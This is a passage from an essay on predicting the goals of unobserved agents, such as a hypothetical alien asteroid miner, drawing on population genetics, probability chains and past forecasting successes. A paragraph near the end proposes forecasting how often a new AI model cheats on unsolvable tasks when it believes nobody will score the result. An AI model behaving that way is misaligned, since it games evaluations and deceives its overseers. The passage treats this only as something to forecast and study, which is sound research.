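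The formula assumes that the advantage is the same whether the trait is rare or common. This assumption fails when individuals carry two copies of a gene and benefit only if both are the new variant. While the variant is rare, few individuals have two copies of it, so selection hardly affects it. If having both copies gives an advantage of 1%, the variant takes about 100,000 generations to rise from 1 in 1,000 to 99%, instead of 1,150.

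The advantage may also change from one generation to the next. *Predicting population genetic change in an autocorrelated random environment* explains that the yearly or generational advantages add up in the log-odds, and that the uncertainty of the total grows with time. Suppose the advantage averages 0.01% but varies independently each generation, with a standard deviation of 10%. After 115,000 generations, the expected gain in log-odds is still 11.5, but its standard deviation is 34. The favoured trait then has more than a one-in-three chance of being rarer than when it started.

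### When chance outweighs selection

In a small population, a useful trait can disappear because the few individuals that have it happen to die young. *Splendor and misery of adaptation* (Koonin, 2016) gives the usual rule of thumb for when selection outweighs chance. The rule uses s, the proportional reproductive advantage a variant gives, and Nₑ, the *effective population size*, which is the size of an idealized population in which chance would matter as much as it does in the real one. Selection determines what happens to the variant if Nₑ × s is much greater than 1, and chance does if it is less than 1. Koonin puts Nₑ at 10,000 to 100,000 for typical animals, so selection has little effect on advantages much below 0.01% in the smaller of these populations. Bacteria have an Nₑ of around a billion, so selection can act on far smaller advantages.

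Suppose ten individuals out of 10,000 have a new trait, and each individual has one copy of each gene. A standard formula in population genetics gives a trait with no effect a 0.1% chance of eventually taking over. An advantage of 0.01% raises this to only about 0.23%, and an advantage of 1% to about 18%. So even a trait with a 1% advantage usually dies out, and the 1,150 generations are the time it needs if it happens to survive the early generations. Finding that the trait with the 0.01% advantage had taken over would be very weak evidence that it was useful, because a useless trait would take over almost half as often.

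Selection also cannot act until the variant appears. Suppose a mutation occurs once in 100 million births and gives an advantage of 1%. A single new copy has only about a 2% chance of escaping early extinction. In a population of 10,000, the mutation appears about once in 10,000 generations, so one that lasts should take about 500,000 generations to appear, far longer than the 1,150 or so it then needs to spread. A population of a billion produces ten such mutants every generation, so one that lasts should appear after about five generations. Kreiner similarly connects the many recent origins of herbicide resistance in the American weed with its enormous population.

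Most of these figures concern genes, and a desire may depend on hundreds of genes. But the figures still help us question any claim that evolution "must have" produced a certain goal, because we can ask how large the ancestral population was, how much the goal helped, and for how long. We don't know any of these things for aliens, although a goal with a large effect on survival is a safer guess than one with a subtle effect.

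Koonin recommends that biologists start by assuming that a feature spread or persisted by chance, and claim a function only when the evidence rules chance out. The ENCODE project announced that 80% of the human genome was functional, largely because cells copy nearly all of it into RNA. Estimates based on how much of the genome natural selection has preserved give no more than about 10%. If the lower figure is right, inferring that a stretch of DNA has a function because cells copy it into RNA would usually be wrong. Biologists can make this mistake even with human cells to study in a laboratory, and we have to infer the functions of alien features without any such help.

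### Combining the doubts

An argument can have a strong conclusion and still deserve only moderate confidence, because the argument itself may be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked this out for calculations of catastrophic risk. Let A mean that the argument is sound, and B that its prediction is true. Then

P(B) = P(A) · P(B | A) + P(not A) · P(B | not A).

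Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then the overall probability is just over one in a million. Almost all of the risk comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed. Doubt about an argument lowers very high probabilities in the same way.

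For the asteroid miner, let A mean that the first five assumptions all hold. If each has a probability of 0.9, given that the earlier ones hold, then P(A) is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. The sixth assumption, from function to goal, goes into P(B | A). Suppose this is also 0.9. The miner might value its kin even if the argument fails, for example because engineers told it to protect machines of the same model, so let P(B | not A) be 0.3. The prediction then has a probability of

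0.59 × 0.9 + 0.41 × 0.3 ≈ 0.65.

These inputs are illustrative, and nobody has measured them. An estimate of 0.9 is generous for the sixth assumption, given how many goals can lie behind one function. If we lower it to 0.5 and keep the other inputs fixed, the prediction falls to about 0.42. Making the sixth assumption certain would raise the prediction only to about 0.71, because the other five are still uncertain.

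A second argument can help if it doesn't share the first one's weaknesses because, as Ord and colleagues note, two independent arguments are less likely to fail together than either is to fail alone. If each has a 0.41 chance of failing, the chance that both fail is about 0.17. With the same values of 0.9 and 0.3, confidence in the prediction rises from 0.65 to about 0.80. But independent arguments are hard to find in this field. Predictions from ancestral selection and from instrumental convergence, for example, can both fail because the agent doesn't pursue goals at all.

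### The multiple-stage fallacy

Multiplying a chain of probabilities risks producing an estimate that is too low. In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump at best a 50% chance at each, or about 2% overall. *Multiple stage fallacy* recounts that Trump had passed four of them by late March. Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance of passing the remaining two, but prediction markets gave Trump 75%, and he went on to win.

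The low advance estimate may have been reasonable. The more likely mistake was in the later stages, where Silver should have asked how Trump would do after he had already surprised everyone four times. People find it hard to imagine that situation, and they tend to choose middling probabilities because anything close to 1 sounds overconfident. They can therefore make almost any outcome look improbable by dividing it into enough stages. If the right probability for each of five stages is 0.95 and a cautious person writes 0.9, the product is 0.59 instead of 0.77. With ten stages, it is 0.35 instead of 0.60.

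The assumptions about the miner are probably connected in this way. If we learnt that its ancestors had been through long, strong selection for helping relatives, we would also be more confident that suitable variants had existed, because selection can't act for long on a difference that isn't there. Suppose the five probabilities should be 0.9, 0.95, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97. Then P(A) is about 0.78, and the prediction rises from 0.65 to about 0.77.

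Ignoring such connections can do serious harm. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* describes the trial of Sally Clark, an English mother who lost two babies. A paediatrician multiplied the one-in-8,500 chance of an unexplained cot death by itself and told the court that the chance of two was about one in 73 million. He couldn't simply multiply, because a family that has had one such death may have a higher risk of another, for instance from an inherited condition. Clark was convicted in 1999 and spent three years in prison before a court overturned the verdict.

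Yudkowsky recommends giving up this style of reasoning. That seems too strong, because a chain of probabilities at least shows where people disagree, and the formula used here allows for the prediction to come true in some other way. Someone who avoids chains can also make the opposite mistake. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* warns about arguments that list many ways for something to happen. If we list seven independent routes to a goal and give each a 10% chance, the goal has a 52% chance of arising. If the right figure is 3%, the chance is only 19%. The best precaution is probably to estimate the final probability directly as well, and to look for the reason if the two estimates are far apart.

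### Precision against confidence

Some predictions about the miner hardly depend on the chain. The three below use illustrative probabilities and the same 0.59 chance that the first five assumptions hold.

| Prediction | Probability if the assumptions hold | Probability if they don't | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| It uses energy | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 | Nearly 1 |
| It resists destruction | 0.95 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
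| It values kin | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.65 |

The first prediction follows from physics, since nothing can mine asteroids without using energy. It is true whether the miner evolved or was built, and whether or not it wants anything. Natural selection and instrumental convergence both support the second prediction, though there are exceptions, such as an agent built to dismantle itself when the asteroid is empty. The third prediction holds only if the agent has relatives, has a history in which helping them was an advantage, and has kept the motive to help through any later redesign.

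Astronomers can use the first prediction by searching for waste heat. But Djorgovski notes that black holes and stars hidden in dust also give off heat, so a search for heat alone would find many things that aren't alive. Somebody about to negotiate with the miner might want to know whether to threaten its offspring or offer to protect them, so they would find the third prediction much more useful, but they would also take the greatest risk by relying on it.

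Adding detail cannot make a prediction more probable. "It values kin and would die to save two siblings" cannot be more likely than "it values kin", however natural the longer description sounds. A forecaster who wants to be both confident and useful should start with the least specific prediction that would change a decision, and add each further detail only when there is a separate reason for it.

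### Projection and hindsight

People often imagine aliens with details taken from themselves and their own society, including its latest technology. In 1835 a New York newspaper, *The Sun*, caused a sensation with a hoax report that astronomers had discovered furry people with bat-like wings on the Moon. Later, Percival Lowell mapped canals on Mars and took them for the irrigation works of an advanced civilization, but they were an optical illusion. Djorgovski also describes how Guglielmo Marconi, a pioneer of radio, thought that Martians were sending him the letter M in Morse code, although the signals' frequencies were too low to get through the Earth's upper atmosphere.

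In his essay *Humans in Funny Suits*, on the website Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky suggests why it is so hard to avoid expecting other kinds of agents to behave like humans. Nobody understands the human brain well enough to calculate what a person will do, so we predict other people by imagining ourselves in their position. This works because their brains are like ours. When we do the same with an alien or an artificial agent, we predict how a human would behave, but the prediction comes just as easily and feels just as convincing. For example, a writer may give an alien a crystal body but still have it take offence as a twentieth-century American would.

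We can test some of these arguments by applying them to termites. Termites have been successful for a very long time, which counts against the claim that any successful species must value the freedom of its members. This check only works for claims about success in general. A claim about species that build telescopes needs a different test, and humans are the only example we have. Rejecting every prediction that fits humans would also be a mistake, since we are subject to the same physics and mathematics as everything else. For example, the best time to leave a berry patch is the same for a person and a bird in the same circumstances.

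Djorgovski thinks the goals of advanced aliens may be beyond us, as human science is beyond our pets. Even if he is right, we don't need to understand a goal to predict some of its effects. A cat that knows nothing about employment can still learn that its owner leaves the house every morning. But the cat has seen its owner leave many times, and we would have to make predictions about the miner without any such experience.

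Hindsight causes a related problem. If we discovered that the miner was peaceful, someone could explain that only cooperative species manage to build spacecraft, and if it was violent, that only ruthless competitors get so far. Since either outcome would be equally easy to explain, the outcome supports neither explanation. Koonin warns biologists against just-so stories of this kind.

Searching through many cases increases the risk of mistaking chance for function. *Influenza Virus Drug Resistance* warns that a mutation can become more common without being useful, and that researchers who examine a whole genome will come across such flukes. If 1,000 useless mutations each have a 1% chance of becoming common, about ten will, and a clever biologist could probably think of a use for each.

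### Forecasting before looking

We can't check predictions about agents nobody has observed, but we can check the method on cases whose answers the forecaster doesn't yet know. Biologists have occasionally done so. In 1867 Alfred Russel Wallace predicted that Madagascar had a moth with a tongue long enough to reach the nectar of a local orchid, which lies at the bottom of a very long tube. Zoologists described such a moth in 1903, according to the Natural History Museum's *Moth predicted to exist by Darwin and Wallace becomes a new species*. The Wallace Fund says he also correctly predicted that it would be a hawkmoth, which was riskier than predicting only a large moth.

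Wallace inferred a form from a function, and he had a good deal of evidence: the flower itself and a similar moth known from Africa. A closer parallel to predicting an alien's social life comes from the zoologist Richard Alexander. In 1974 he argued that sterile workers are more likely to evolve where parents and offspring live close together in protected nests (Gadagkar 2021, *The Unlikely Stardom of the Naked Mole Rat*). Naked mole-rats, which live in underground colonies where very few individuals breed, turned out to fit this description well. *The Predictive Power of Evolutionary Biology* (1997) presents their discovery as a success for evolutionary prediction.

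Whether the prediction succeeded depends partly on definitions. Biologists call a species *eusocial* if its members divide reproduction, live in overlapping generations and care for the young together. *The naked truth* reports that some biologists later proposed stricter definitions, which require permanent castes and would exclude naked mole-rats. A forecaster could therefore claim success or failure by choosing a definition afterwards. A fair test requires the forecaster to say in advance what would count as "valuing kin" or "resisting destruction".

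These famous successes may make prediction seem more reliable than it is, because people remember correct predictions and forget the rest. Systematic tests have had mixed results. De Visser, Elena and colleagues (2018) describe two in *The utility of fitness landscapes and big data for predicting evolution*. In one, researchers had predicted that a bacterial enzyme would adapt to an antibiotic through four particular changes in a strict order, and experiments partly confirmed this. In the other, a plant virus evolved along different paths from the one expected. De Visser and colleagues conclude, in line with the yeast experiments, that predicting general features is more promising than predicting particular mutations.

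Forecasts of a single population over time also vary widely in accuracy. *Increasing our ability to predict contemporary evolution* (Nosil, Flaxman and colleagues, 2020) compares two long studies. Past measurements accounted for about 90% of the variation in the later colour patterns of a stick insect, but only about 14% of the variation in the later beak sizes of one of Darwin's finches. The stick insects are predictable because birds seem to concentrate on whichever pattern is common, which then becomes rarer. Biologists also understand the pressure on the finches well, since droughts change which seeds are available and the seeds determine which beaks do best. But nobody can say when the next drought will come, so even a correct account of selection was not enough to predict the finches' beak sizes.

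To test the inference to goals, an organizer could choose 50 animal lineages and give forecasters only a description of each one's habitat, food, predators and breeding conditions. The forecasters would assign probabilities to what the animals seek or avoid, and to what they would do in an unfamiliar situation. Experimenters would then create that situation, for example by moving a lamp or making a food unpleasant. The organizer would count all 50 results, including those the forecasters got wrong.

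A scoring rule can show whether forecasters are overconfident. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If someone gives 90% to each of 50 predictions and 31 come true, the score is (31 × 0.1² + 19 × 0.9²)/50, or about 0.31. Someone who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25. The first forecaster was right more often than not but scored worse because 90% was too high.

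The same test would work for artificial agents. Before a developer releases a new model, forecasters could study how it was trained and predict how often it will cheat on a task with no honest solution when it believes nobody will score the result. New models come out often enough for forecasters to learn from their mistakes within months. They would need to record their predictions before anyone published the results, and compare them with a simple rule such as "the new model will cheat as often as the last one did". If they couldn't beat that rule, their theories about training pressure wouldn't be improving their predictions.

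Related cases are easier to predict, so the organizer should hold back whole groups as well as single species. Someone who has studied nine kinds of duck will do well on the tenth without knowing anything about selection. In a harder test, forecasters would study vertebrates and then answer questions about insects or octopuses, or study one company's models and then answer questions about a system trained differently on different data. If their accuracy falls steadily as the held-back group becomes more distant, we should expect it to be lower still for the asteroid miner, which has no relatives on Earth.
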